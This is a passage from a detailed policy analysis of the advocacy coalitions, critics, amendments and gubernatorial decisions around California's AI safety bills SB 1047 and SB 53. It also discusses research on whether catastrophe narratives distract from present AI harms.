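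Few open-source developers would have had direct duties under SB 1047, because its $100 million training-cost threshold was far beyond what a university or volunteer project could spend. They had more reason to worry that the law would make large companies such as Meta less willing to release their best models for free, which would hurt everyone who builds on them. Mozilla's objection was therefore that SB 1047 might take away an existing benefit, which differs from EFF's argument that the bill might distract legislators from present harms.

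### The groups that joined for SB 53

Two technology and consumer groups signed the August 2025 joint letter, published by Encode, that gave detailed reasons for supporting SB 53. Sacha Haworth signed for Tech Oversight California and Mikey Hothi for Common Sense Media. The letter is entirely about catastrophic risk and contains nothing about children, Common Sense Media's main concern, or about which people a disaster would hurt most.

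The letter does include an argument close to Consumer Watchdog's. Its signatories pointed out that large developers had themselves warned of serious risks and promised to address them, but had no duty to tell the public how or to report serious incidents. Haworth has criticized large technology companies, so this argument probably appealed to her more than the letter's praise for AI's potential.

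TechEquity Action didn't sign the August letter, although it had registered support by July. Its views are easier to trace than those of most groups that only registered a position, because legislative staff had quoted its sister organization TechEquity's AI principles in two analyses of SB 1047. According to these principles:

- people affected by AI should have a say in technology that controls their access to jobs, housing and health care;
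- developers, vendors and companies that use AI should have to prove that their tools don't cause harm;
- regulation has to deal with concentrated power and with how little the public knows compared with companies.

SB 53 partly addresses the public's lack of information. It doesn't cover hiring, housing or health care, or make a company prove that its model is safe. TechEquity Action may have thought that one of the three principles was enough, but the list doesn't include its reasons. Committee staff wrote in July 2025 that "technology equity advocacy groups" had joined the Secure AI Project in making arguments nearly identical to those in the August letter. TechEquity Action could have been one of those groups.

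The Center for Digital Democracy, which works on privacy and digital marketing, and ParentsTogether Action, a parents' organization, joined later, between July and September. Neither signed the August letter, and the September analysis only lists their names. They most likely joined because they wanted more oversight of technology companies, since SB 53 contains nothing specifically about advertising or children.

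### Which argument lasted

SB 53 fits the argument about corporate accountability better than the argument about unequal exposure. The bill bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless a company made them reasonably and in good faith (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). A company that removes information from its published documents must give its reasons and keep the full version for five years. Watchdog groups can use rules like these to compare a company's conduct with its promises.

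Whistleblower protection also has broad appeal. In *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, a short CalMatters guide to SB 53, Johnson reported that AI researchers had called for such protection out of concern about AI worsening existing inequality and about harm it might do in the future.

SB 53 limits what watchdogs can learn about AI companies and doesn't let consumer groups sue to enforce its penalties. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists and advocacy groups will see only anonymized summaries. Late amendments also made companies' assessments of the risks from models used internally confidential.

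| Group | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Known reason | Mentioned catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOW | Wrote to Newsom in support | Not listed | Unequal exposure; accountability | Yes |
| Fund Her | Wrote to Newsom in support | Not listed | Guardrails before it is too late | Yes |
| Latino Community Foundation | Registered support | Not listed | None given | Unknown |
| Consumer Watchdog | Wrote in support | Not listed | Accountability | Yes |
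| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Support if amended | Not listed | Wanted CalCompute alone | Yes, as a distraction |
| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended | Registered support | None given | Unknown |
| Tech Oversight California | Not listed | Registered support; signed joint letter | Catastrophic risk; transparency | Yes |
| Common Sense Media | Not listed | Registered support; signed joint letter | Catastrophic risk; transparency | Yes |
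| TechEquity Action | Not listed | Registered support | None given for the bill | Unknown |
| Center for Digital Democracy | Not listed | Registered support | None given | Unknown |
| ParentsTogether Action | Not listed | Registered support | None given | Unknown |

NOW and Fund Her, the two groups that wrote to Newsom about vulnerable people and AI, don't appear on SB 53's lists. Consumer Watchdog, which made the clearest case for accountability, is also missing, so these absences don't show that the argument from unequal exposure in particular lost its appeal. Most of the groups with an interest in accountability that supported SB 53 were new, which suggests that the accountability argument attracted groups in 2025 more successfully than it kept those from 2024.

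NOW and Fund Her may also have had less reason to act in 2025. They wrote to Newsom about SB 1047 after it passed the Legislature, when a veto seemed possible. SB 53 was less controversial, so the campaign had less need of new allies at the last minute. If the groups did write to him at the same stage in 2025, their letters wouldn't be on any committee's list.

### The civil-rights groups missing from the lists

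The argument from unequal exposure should have appealed most to organizations that represent people who already suffer more in disasters. Yet the Assembly privacy committee's lists for the two bills do not include the American Civil Liberties Union's California affiliates, the racial-justice group Color of Change, the NAACP or any disability-rights organization. The committee analyses give no reason for these absences, and an organization can support or object to a bill without writing to that committee.

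Staff discussed some of these organizations' concerns in the analyses themselves. In 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted at length from the Biden administration's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, including its passages on algorithmic discrimination and accessibility for people with disabilities. In July 2025 the committee listed bias and privacy violations among the harms AI was already causing, and described a secret experiment on Reddit in which a chatbot posed as a Black man and criticized the Black Lives Matter movement (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

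Neither bill would have addressed these problems. A civil-rights lawyer could have agreed with much of the background in either analysis and still found nothing in the bill that would help a client. That would be an understandable reason to work on another bill instead, but there is no evidence that any of the missing organizations stayed out for this reason.

The Latino Community Foundation was the only organization on the June 2024 list that works mainly for a racial or ethnic community in California. The list of supporters when SB 53 reached its final vote was much longer but included no such organization.

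## Critics who said SB 1047 addressed the wrong harms

The most prominent advocate of the complaint that SB 1047 ignored present harms was Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, rather than a civil-rights group or an AI ethics researcher. Trade associations made a similar complaint. Many of the professors who opposed the bill were worried instead about its effect on open models and university research.

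### Zoe Lofgren's letter

On August 7, 2024, Lofgren wrote to Wiener that SB 1047 seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". She represented San Jose and was the senior Democrat on the House science committee, which handles AI legislation. Her letter named five risks that she thought the bill largely ignored: misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job displacement (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that discrimination and misinformation were already hurting people, but there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

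Lofgren also doubted that the bill could work, because it relied on tests that researchers hadn't yet standardized and on guidance that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hadn't finished. She feared that companies would stop releasing open models if they were liable for how others used them. She supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, but she asked the Legislature to set the bill aside for further study.

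Ro Khanna, another Silicon Valley Democrat, took a similar position. In a statement that Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps* reprinted, he said he wanted AI rules to protect workers and to address misinformation, deepfakes and growing wealth inequality. He agreed that AI needed legislation but thought SB 1047 would be ineffective and punish small businesses. On August 15 he, Lofgren and six other House Democrats from California wrote to Newsom. According to the San Francisco Chronicle (2024), they criticized the bill for focusing on the most extreme harms and giving too little attention to deepfakes and disinformation.

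Lofgren wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly on August 19, this time with Anna Eshoo, another Bay Area Democrat. Legislators had amended the bill by then, but Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) thought it still put speculative misuse ahead of misuse that was already happening, such as scams and nonconsensual pornography. To prevent biological weapons, they preferred federal controls on the physical equipment needed to make them.

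The two representatives said they could support CalCompute, the whistleblower protections and the new public reporting requirements. SB 53 consisted mostly of those three things, so it answered much of their criticism, but it covered none of the five risks in Lofgren's first letter. Critics who cared most about which harms the state addressed had as much reason to object to SB 53 as to SB 1047, yet this complaint was much less prominent in 2025. This suggests that many of those who made it in 2024 cared at least as much about SB 1047's burdens on developers. Lofgren praised Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), citing the need for empirical data and her preference for federal rules.

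### Wiener's reply

Wiener answered Lofgren's first letter within four days, and in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024) he rejected the word "existential". He said that, whatever anyone thought of scenarios from *The Terminator*, the bill was about severe but tangible dangers, such as new pathogens and cyberattacks on the electric grid or the banks.

The bill's text supports him, since a disaster far smaller than human extinction could still count as critical harm. But Lofgren had some basis for the label. In June, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had called the bill "a strong framework for effective oversight" in the face of AI systems that might escape control and cause human extinction. Legislators who read that analysis could reasonably have thought extinction was one of the bill's main concerns.

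As evidence of the risk, Wiener noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified help with weapons as a potential threat from their models. He also cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected advanced models to be able to create new pathogens soon. These were predictions, so they didn't meet Lofgren's standard of demonstrable harm. But any law against rare disasters would struggle to meet that standard. A state can count the victims of deepfakes before it acts, but it might not have conclusive evidence of the danger of an AI-designed epidemic until one occurred.

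Wiener's main answer was about procedure. Congress often combines many proposals into one large bill, he wrote, while California usually considers them one at a time. The Legislature had started the session with more than 50 bills related to AI, and about 30 were still moving. He listed nine that he said he supported. Sorted by the risks in Lofgren's letter, they look like this:

| Risk in Lofgren's letter | Bills in Wiener's reply |
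|---|---|
| Misinformation | AB 2355, labels on AI-made political advertisements; AB 2655, deceptive election content on large platforms; AB 2839, altered campaign material; AB 3211, disclosure by chatbots; SB 942, tools for detecting AI-made content |
| Discrimination | AB 2930, impact assessments for automated decision tools |
| Nonconsensual deepfakes | AB 1836, replicas of dead performers and other personalities; AB 1856, sexual deepfakes; SB 933, AI-made child sexual abuse images |
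| Environmental damage | None |
| Job displacement | None |

Wiener's reply was therefore strong on three of the five risks but didn't address the other two. He didn't claim to cover all five, since he introduced the list as a response to concerns about discrimination, deepfakes and misinformation. The automation bills that unions were backing that session partly filled the gap on jobs.

The list of pending bills is a good answer to critics who thought SB 1047 was defective because it left out deepfakes, since one bill doesn't have to cover harms that other bills address. But the distraction argument is about the Legislature's limited time, and the list doesn't show that each bill got the attention it needed. Whether any of them suffered because of SB 1047 depends on what happened to them.

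### The case for starting with present harms

Critics of the focus on catastrophe have a better argument when they point to present harms than when they claim that catastrophes are imaginary. Many present harms come from systems that work badly, such as a program that wrongly flags a family for welfare fraud, while catastrophic risks mostly come from systems that work very well. A law that covers only the most expensive and capable models will miss the cheap, unreliable ones that landlords, employers and government agencies already use.

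The argument is also about fairness, a concern that *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls "deferred justice". If talent, money and attention go first to unlikely disasters, people who already face discrimination have to wait, perhaps indefinitely, since there will always be a more powerful model to worry about. NOW's argument that disasters hit vulnerable people hardest doesn't fully answer this, because a woman unfairly rejected by an employer's software needs help whether or not a disaster comes.

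Another worry is that early laws shape what officials think AI safety means. If a state's first major AI safety law is about mass casualties, its agencies may hire experts in weapons and cybersecurity and treat discrimination as someone else's responsibility. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as humanlike, cites a related argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

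Some critics add that talk of extinction suits AI companies, because it makes their products sound powerful and draws attention from the damage they do now. This argument was only partly convincing in California, where technology companies opposed a bill that took the technology's power seriously. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reported that none of the dozens of AI bills that year drew more hostility from large technology companies, startup founders and investors than SB 1047. Google claimed the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI.

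Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction argument into premises and question each one. One premise is that discussing existential risk increases hype about AI and investment in it. They think it more likely that ChatGPT increased interest and investment, and that people then began worrying about where faster development might lead. They also doubt that more hype would necessarily distract from present harms. Companies, for example, still worry about immediate harms because these can damage their brands.

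These objections are reasonable against a broad claim about public debate, but weaker against the narrower claim about legislators' limited time, which doesn't depend on hype.

### What AI ethics researchers said about the bills

The best-known academic critics of existential-risk arguments had limited involvement with SB 1047. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), attacked effective altruism's influence on AI safety in an essay for *Wired*. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have also argued that a focus on future existential threats obscures the harm that current systems cause. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna of DAIR made the same point in a 2023 *Scientific American* article headed "AI Causes Real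 Harm."

None of these is a statement about the California bills. No public position on SB 1047 is easy to find from Gebru, DAIR, the AI Now Institute (which studies the power of large technology companies) or Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and runs the messaging service Signal. Neither DAIR nor AI Now is on the Assembly privacy committee's lists of supporters and opponents for June 2024 or September 2025. It is less clear whether Bender or the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor commented on SB 1047, or whether any of these people commented on SB 53.

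Critics of SB 1047 nevertheless cited their work. In a footnote, Lofgren and Eshoo told the Speaker that Bender's testimony to Congress in October 2023 had "directly contradicted many of the assumptions underpinning SB 1047". Bender testified almost four months before Wiener introduced the bill, so she can't have been commenting on its text. Lofgren and Eshoo also cited a paper by Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe as evidence that AI safety researchers disagreed about their field's scope and definitions.

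In a footnote to her first letter, Lofgren cited Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 paper on the societal impact of open models to support her claim that there was little evidence of mass casualties. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had already used Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the hacker's email, and Dean Ball used a similar one in which the hacker was attacking a wastewater plant.

These letters are weak evidence that AI ethics researchers opposed SB 1047, though some of them probably did. Gebru and Bender could have thought the bill misguided, welcomed its whistleblower protections, or ignored it to work on other laws, and any of these would be consistent with what they had written. Their silence is also weak evidence that they accepted the bill.

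### Open models and university research

Fei-Fei Li, who later helped lead Newsom's working group, published a commentary against SB 1047 in *Fortune* on August 6, 2024, the day before Lofgren's letter. Li called the bill well-meaning but thought it would most harm those already at a disadvantage against large companies, including universities, the public sector and small technology firms. The California Chamber of Commerce summarized the commentary approvingly for its members.

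She argued that universities would struggle to train the next generation of researchers if companies released fewer models, because students and academic researchers can't afford to train the largest ones and study released models instead. She also thought developers couldn't possibly predict every use of their models, and warned that people would hesitate to build on a model if its developer could shut it down.

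AI researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California signed a separate statement that year. They too feared that companies would release fewer open models. They also called AI risk forecasting unscientific and described the bill's public benefits as "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical". They were disputing whether anyone could measure the danger. Their wording resembles Lofgren's objection, but their argument didn't require them to hold that discrimination or job loss should come first.

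Andrew Ng belongs partly in both camps. He told Goldman that some proposals for AI regulation were sensible but that SB 1047 was not. He also said the bill's amendments hadn't dealt with concerns that he and many others in technology shared. The rules he wanted against deepfake pornography were already before the Legislature in AB 1856, but passing that bill wouldn't have removed his objections to SB 1047.

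Li's objection also differed from that of critics who wanted the state to focus on present harms, because different amendments to SB 1047 would have met each one. A chapter on discrimination would not have helped a professor who feared losing access to open models, and an exemption for open models would have satisfied many academics without doing anything about biased hiring software. Lofgren made both objections, which may be why people often treat them as one.

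Some of the concern about open models came from a misunderstanding of the bill. Lofgren wrote that developers would have to be able to turn off their systems "at any time", and Li made a similar claim. Wiener pointed out to Lofgren that the shutdown requirement didn't cover downloaded copies, and in September Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* corrected the same claim.

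The fear that companies would stop releasing models is harder to dismiss. Lofgren noted that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, had just advised monitoring open models for signs of danger rather than restricting them. *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, from the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, argued that the bill would reduce access to the most advanced AI and so defeat its stated aim of keeping innovation open to academics and startups.

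Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Goldman that the bill might also cover models trained by public bodies, philanthropies and coalitions of researchers. He thought such models were indispensable for understanding the technology and regulating it well. Few of these groups could have reached the bill's cost threshold, so this was mostly a concern about the future, but his reasoning was close to that behind CalCompute.

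### The "science fiction" charge

When the Assembly passed SB 1047, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that describes itself as center-left, responded with a press release titled *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*. Todd O'Boyle, the group's senior technology policy director, said the Legislature was passing laws based on "science fiction fantasies" and compared the bill with *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*. He wanted lawmakers to focus instead on "real-life bad actors and harms."

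Chamber of Progress' longer explanation of its position, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, does not mention those harms. It argues that the bill would burden startups, leave developers unsure what the law required, threaten them with prison for perjury and violate the right to free speech. Neither document mentions a bill on discrimination, deepfakes or job loss that the group supported. The groups that joined it in asking Newsom for a veto included the R Street Institute and TechFreedom, which generally favor light regulation and so were unlikely to campaign for stricter rules on present harms.

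The California Chamber of Commerce preferred regulating high-risk uses of AI. This was a coherent position, and a bill such as AB 2930, on automated decisions, gave business groups a chance to act on it. But the Chamber evidently had objections to regulating uses as well. In another notice to members, headed "Costly Anti-AI Bills Added to List", it opposed five proposals that it said would overregulate businesses' use of AI tools and might ban some of them.

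Wiener told Lofgren that some of the technology companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed "some or all" of the nine bills on his list. He didn't name the companies or say which bills each one opposed, and he had an interest in making his opponents look insincere. His claim is consistent with the Chamber's notice, but it doesn't prove that every company that complained about hypothetical risks opposed rules on real ones.

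Some opponents in business may well have been sincere. Daniel Jeffries, who ran an AI startup, told Goldman that he would rather discuss autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and scammers who clone a mother's voice to steal money. A law could address each of these specific dangers. His complaint also shows how differently people understood the word "hypothetical", since autonomous weapons could kill a great many people too.

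The argument that SB 1047 ignored real harms could be right even if some of the people making it were insincere, but the industry's use of it made life harder for advocates who meant it. By the end of August, a legislator could have heard it from a trade association that wanted less regulation or from a member of Congress who said she wanted a different kind. Ethics researchers who agreed with it would have found themselves on the same side as companies they had spent years criticizing, which might be one reason for their silence.

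### Do warnings about catastrophe reduce concern about present harms?

The distraction argument relies partly on the psychological claim that people who hear about AI ending the world will care less about biased algorithms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants from the survey platform Prolific. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants from the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 each from the United States and Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 from the United States.

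The researchers assigned one group of participants to read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about AI's immediate problems, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated several statements about what AI could cause, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

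People who read about existential threats became more convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe. Their ratings of present harms changed as follows:

| Rating of present harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| They are likely (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact would be large (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

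Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few will seem to succeed by chance, so they corrected for this. After the correction, only the increase of 0.18 in the first experiment was statistically significant. The drop of 0.42 in the second, the only result that supports the distraction argument, just missed the usual cutoff (its adjusted p-value was 0.051, and the cutoff is below 0.05). It didn't recur in the third and largest experiment.

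In that experiment, participants in every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate about the two kinds of risk "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming articles don't make ordinary people indifferent to present harms, but they can't show what years of such coverage would do. The participants were also volunteers on a paid survey site, balanced for gender and political views but not necessarily typical in other ways.

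The more serious limitation is that survey respondents can rate harms without choosing between them. A respondent can give both discrimination and pandemics a nine out of ten, but a legislator has to decide which bill to spend a week negotiating, and a foundation has to decide which organization gets the grant. Hoes and Gilardi measured public opinion, so their results don't show how legislators or foundations would choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* draws the same distinction, concluding that the experiments are evidence against distraction among individuals but leave open its effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

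### How far safety and ethics researchers work together

Three recent studies suggest that researchers on the two kinds of risk usually work apart, although each study has weaknesses. If these researchers worked together closely, money and attention spent on one kind of risk would often help with the other.

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics research. They used keyword lists and a language model to find 6,442 papers on these subjects among more than 100,000 from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. A paper counted as mixed if it contained keywords from both lists, and only 9.5 percent did. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same category. A researcher in one field could reach 16.9 percent of those in the other through at most five co-author links, compared with 21.5 percent if the labels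 had been assigned at random.

But 51 percent of those authors had used keywords from both fields, so many had at least some contact with the other side's subject. Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the two fields depends on a few well-connected researchers. The top 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was 52.9 percent. Most of that dependence therefore seems to come from the shape of the network, in which some authors have far more collaborators than others.

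Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied how AI ethics and AI safety papers engage with each other's field, using 3,555 papers up to July 2025. About half came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and the rest came from safety laboratories, individual researchers and an earlier collection of safety papers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. The two researchers checked 272 of the scores. Their agreement with the model was modest at first and became substantial after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their judgments.

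| How the paper treats the other field | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Little engagement and little integration ("disengagement") | About 95 percent of the total |
| Includes the other field's concerns without discussing its positions in depth | 72 |
| Engages with the other field and tries to combine the two | 59 |
| Confronts or rejects the other field | 32 |

The word "disengagement" overstates the hostility behind the 95 percent figure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but they also count a purely technical paper as disengaged if its author had no reason to mention ethics. Specialists in most sciences ignore most work in neighboring fields without intending a slight.

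Open conflict was surprisingly rare in the papers, given how heated the argument has been in newspapers and on social media. About 1.5 percent of ethics papers confronted the safety field, and 0.3 percent of safety papers confronted ethics. Safety papers mentioned ethics more often than ethics papers mentioned safety, but usually only in passing.

For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17, mainly to find out what they thought of research with human participants. Those in technical fields valued such research less than others did and collaborated less across disciplines. Bo and colleagues recruited most of their participants through a conference that tries to bring safety and ethics together, so researchers with no interest in the other field are probably underrepresented.

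AI ethics and AI safety researchers share some interests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both study how to explain what AI systems do, how to test them reliably and how to prevent misuse, and that both see weak governance and a lack of transparency as problems. On governance, ethics researchers are more interested in who is accountable for harm, while safety researchers are more interested in whether a system is reliable. A law that makes developers publish their safety tests could be useful to both, but ethics researchers would also want tests for discrimination, which neither California bill required.

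## What the coalition won, what it gave up, and how far it mattered

The alliance of AI safety groups and groups focused on AI's present harms failed to get SB 1047 signed but succeeded with SB 53, a much weaker bill. The Legislature passed both, so Newsom's decisions determined the outcomes.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024) noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected mainly that SB 1047 selected models by cost and computing power instead of actual risk. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" while holding back useful innovation.

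He also complained that the bill ignored whether a company used an AI system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He said it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them.

That complaint resembles the one made by present-harm advocates, who wanted rules for the software that helps decide who gets a job or an apartment. But Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a disaster before acting. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and he didn't argue that attention to catastrophe distracts from present harms. He also listed the current risks that other bills had addressed that year, including deepfakes, threats to privacy and disruption at work, but he didn't include discrimination in that list.

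The high-risk test also fits present harms much better than catastrophic ones. A hiring program can discriminate only if an employer uses it to choose workers, so it makes sense to regulate that use. But a chatbot that can explain how to make a biological weapon is dangerous even if most people use it for harmless tasks such as homework.

Like SB 1047, SB 53 applies whether or not anyone uses a developer's models for critical decisions. It selects developers by computing power and revenue. Fortune (2024) reported after the veto that Newsom wanted a future bill to cover only AI in high-risk settings, but SB 53, which he signed, has no such limit. He may have been consistent, since his complaint was about stringent standards and SB 53's are light. Still, he evidently didn't think the lack of a high-risk test was enough reason to reject a bill on frontier models.

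Business groups had used similar language. The California Chamber of Commerce wanted the state to regulate high-risk uses of AI instead of the technology itself, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) warned Wiener that SB 1047 would hinder innovation and investment. CBS News reported that Newsom had told a Salesforce conference earlier in September that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry". He seems to have borrowed the present-harm objection to support a decision he made largely for other reasons.

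### What Anthropic asked for in 2024

By the time Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its supporters had made large concessions. The best-documented requests for changes came from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, promising to support the bill if legislators made all the changes the company proposed.

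Anthropic wanted the state to punish companies for causing catastrophes instead of telling them how to prevent them. A developer would have to publish a safety protocol and be honest about it, but could decide what it contained. If a catastrophe occurred partly because the protocol was poor, the developer would share liability. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices. Its own leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

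Anthropic also wanted to remove provisions that it thought did little to prevent catastrophe, including some of the labor-law provisions and the rules on fair pricing for computing power. The pricing rules addressed the concentrated market power that worried Economic Security California Action. Anthropic objected to whistleblower rules for contractors because they might cover anyone from food vendors to data labelers, who sort and rate material used to train AI. It didn't ask legislators to remove CalCompute.

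Wiener accepted many of the requests on August 15, when the bill passed the Appropriations Committee. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), the amendments removed the perjury penalty, changed the legal standard for developers and eliminated the planned Frontier Model Division. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* quotes Wiener as saying he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from Anthropic, though not all of them.

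Six days later, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version the company had proposed. It thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but was not certain. The table shows what became of eight of the company's July requests in both bills.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but another agency took over some of its powers | No such division |
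| Limit enforcement before harm to publication, honesty and imminent danger | Partly; the state could still seek court orders | Mostly; the state enforces disclosure, reporting and companies' own frameworks |
| Remove criminal penalties | Yes | Civil penalties only |
| Consider the quality of a company's protocol when deciding liability for a catastrophe | Yes | No liability rule for catastrophes |
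| Remove the catch-all category of harm | No | Yes |
| Remove the duty to keep records on computing customers | No | Yes |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents, not 72 hours | No | Yes, except for imminent danger |
| Remove contractors from whistleblower protection | No | Yes |

SB 53 therefore met nearly all of these requests, with the exception of liability, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. In its August letter, the company warned that transparency alone would let developers adopt very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 goes somewhat further than transparency alone because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, but it is still legal for that framework to be weak.

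Safety groups lost the most from the August 2024 amendments, which dropped a specialized agency and cut much of the state's power to penalize a company before anyone was hurt. Groups focused on present harms lost less, because the whistleblower rules and CalCompute survived. The amendments also met one of the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objections by removing the perjury penalty.

But in its August letter, Anthropic also urged the state to "resist the temptation to commandeer SB 1047's provisions to accomplish unrelated goals". That condition was awkward for a union such as SAG-AFTRA, which cared less about the bill's own provisions than about the laws that might follow it.

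The concessions persuaded few critics. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that they were "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities or open-source developers. Lofgren and Eshoo welcomed the added clarity but still saw "substantial problems". KQED reported that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill ill-informed as it headed to Newsom.

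### The late cuts to SB 53

SB 53 became stricter before it became weaker. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the early version as largely a whistleblower bill. In July 2025 Wiener added transparency rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed yearly independent audits from 2030 and a $100 million revenue threshold to spare small startups.

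The major cuts to the bill came within about ten days. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported on August 27 that Wiener was negotiating with tech industry opponents before an Appropriations Committee vote that Friday. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, dates the removal of the audits to that week. By September 5 the bill was nearly in its final form.

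The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns", but did not name the organizations that had asked for each change.

| Provision | Before the cuts | September 5, 2025 | Who asked | Who lost most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | Not public | Safety groups and watchdogs |
| Revenue line for the heaviest duties | $100 million | $500 million | Not public | Safety groups |
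| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Not public; business groups still found $1 million excessive | Both sides of the alliance |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected | AI companies pressed for narrower protection, according to Encode | Whistleblower, privacy and labor groups |
| Local rules on frontier models | Allowed | Preempted (state law overrides them) | Not public | Local advocacy groups |
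| Risk assessments of models used internally | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state | Not public | Safety groups and watchdogs |

Raising the revenue threshold mainly helped mid-sized developers and did no obvious harm to the unions or consumer groups. It could not have satisfied the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies, who objected to any revenue test.

Preemption mattered more to groups that work with city governments, such as Oakland Privacy. But it covers only rules on frontier models, so a city can still, for example, restrict its police department's use of facial recognition.

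A less noticeable change narrowed SB 53's coverage of cyberattacks. In July the bill's list of dangerous capabilities included helping with a cyberattack, but by September a cyberattack counted only if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight. A model that helped a hacker shut down a power grid would therefore probably fall outside the definition. Nathan Calvin had used almost exactly that example to explain why people who doubted stories of rogue AI should support SB 1047.

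Some changes weakened the bill, but legislators also broadened its definition of catastrophic risk by lowering the threshold from death or serious injury to more than 100 people to more than 50.

### Who asked for the cuts

The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organization, tried to find out who was behind the late amendments. Wiener told its reporter he couldn't recall the details, and his office declined to name the people and organizations involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that organizations had sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

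Some of the participants are known. Wiener's staff acknowledged that he had talked with TechNet, a trade group, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Judging by a link in KQED's report on Anthropic's endorsement, a Politico headline about the amendments referred to "apparent input from OpenAI, others". Encode told Johnson that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments.

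Anthropic had asked for the contractor change a year earlier, but it probably didn't want all the cuts. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, it said developers should have to give more detail about their tests and regulators should be able to update the rules. The late amendments had simplified the disclosures and removed the Attorney General's power to update the bill's scope.

### The argument over whistleblowers

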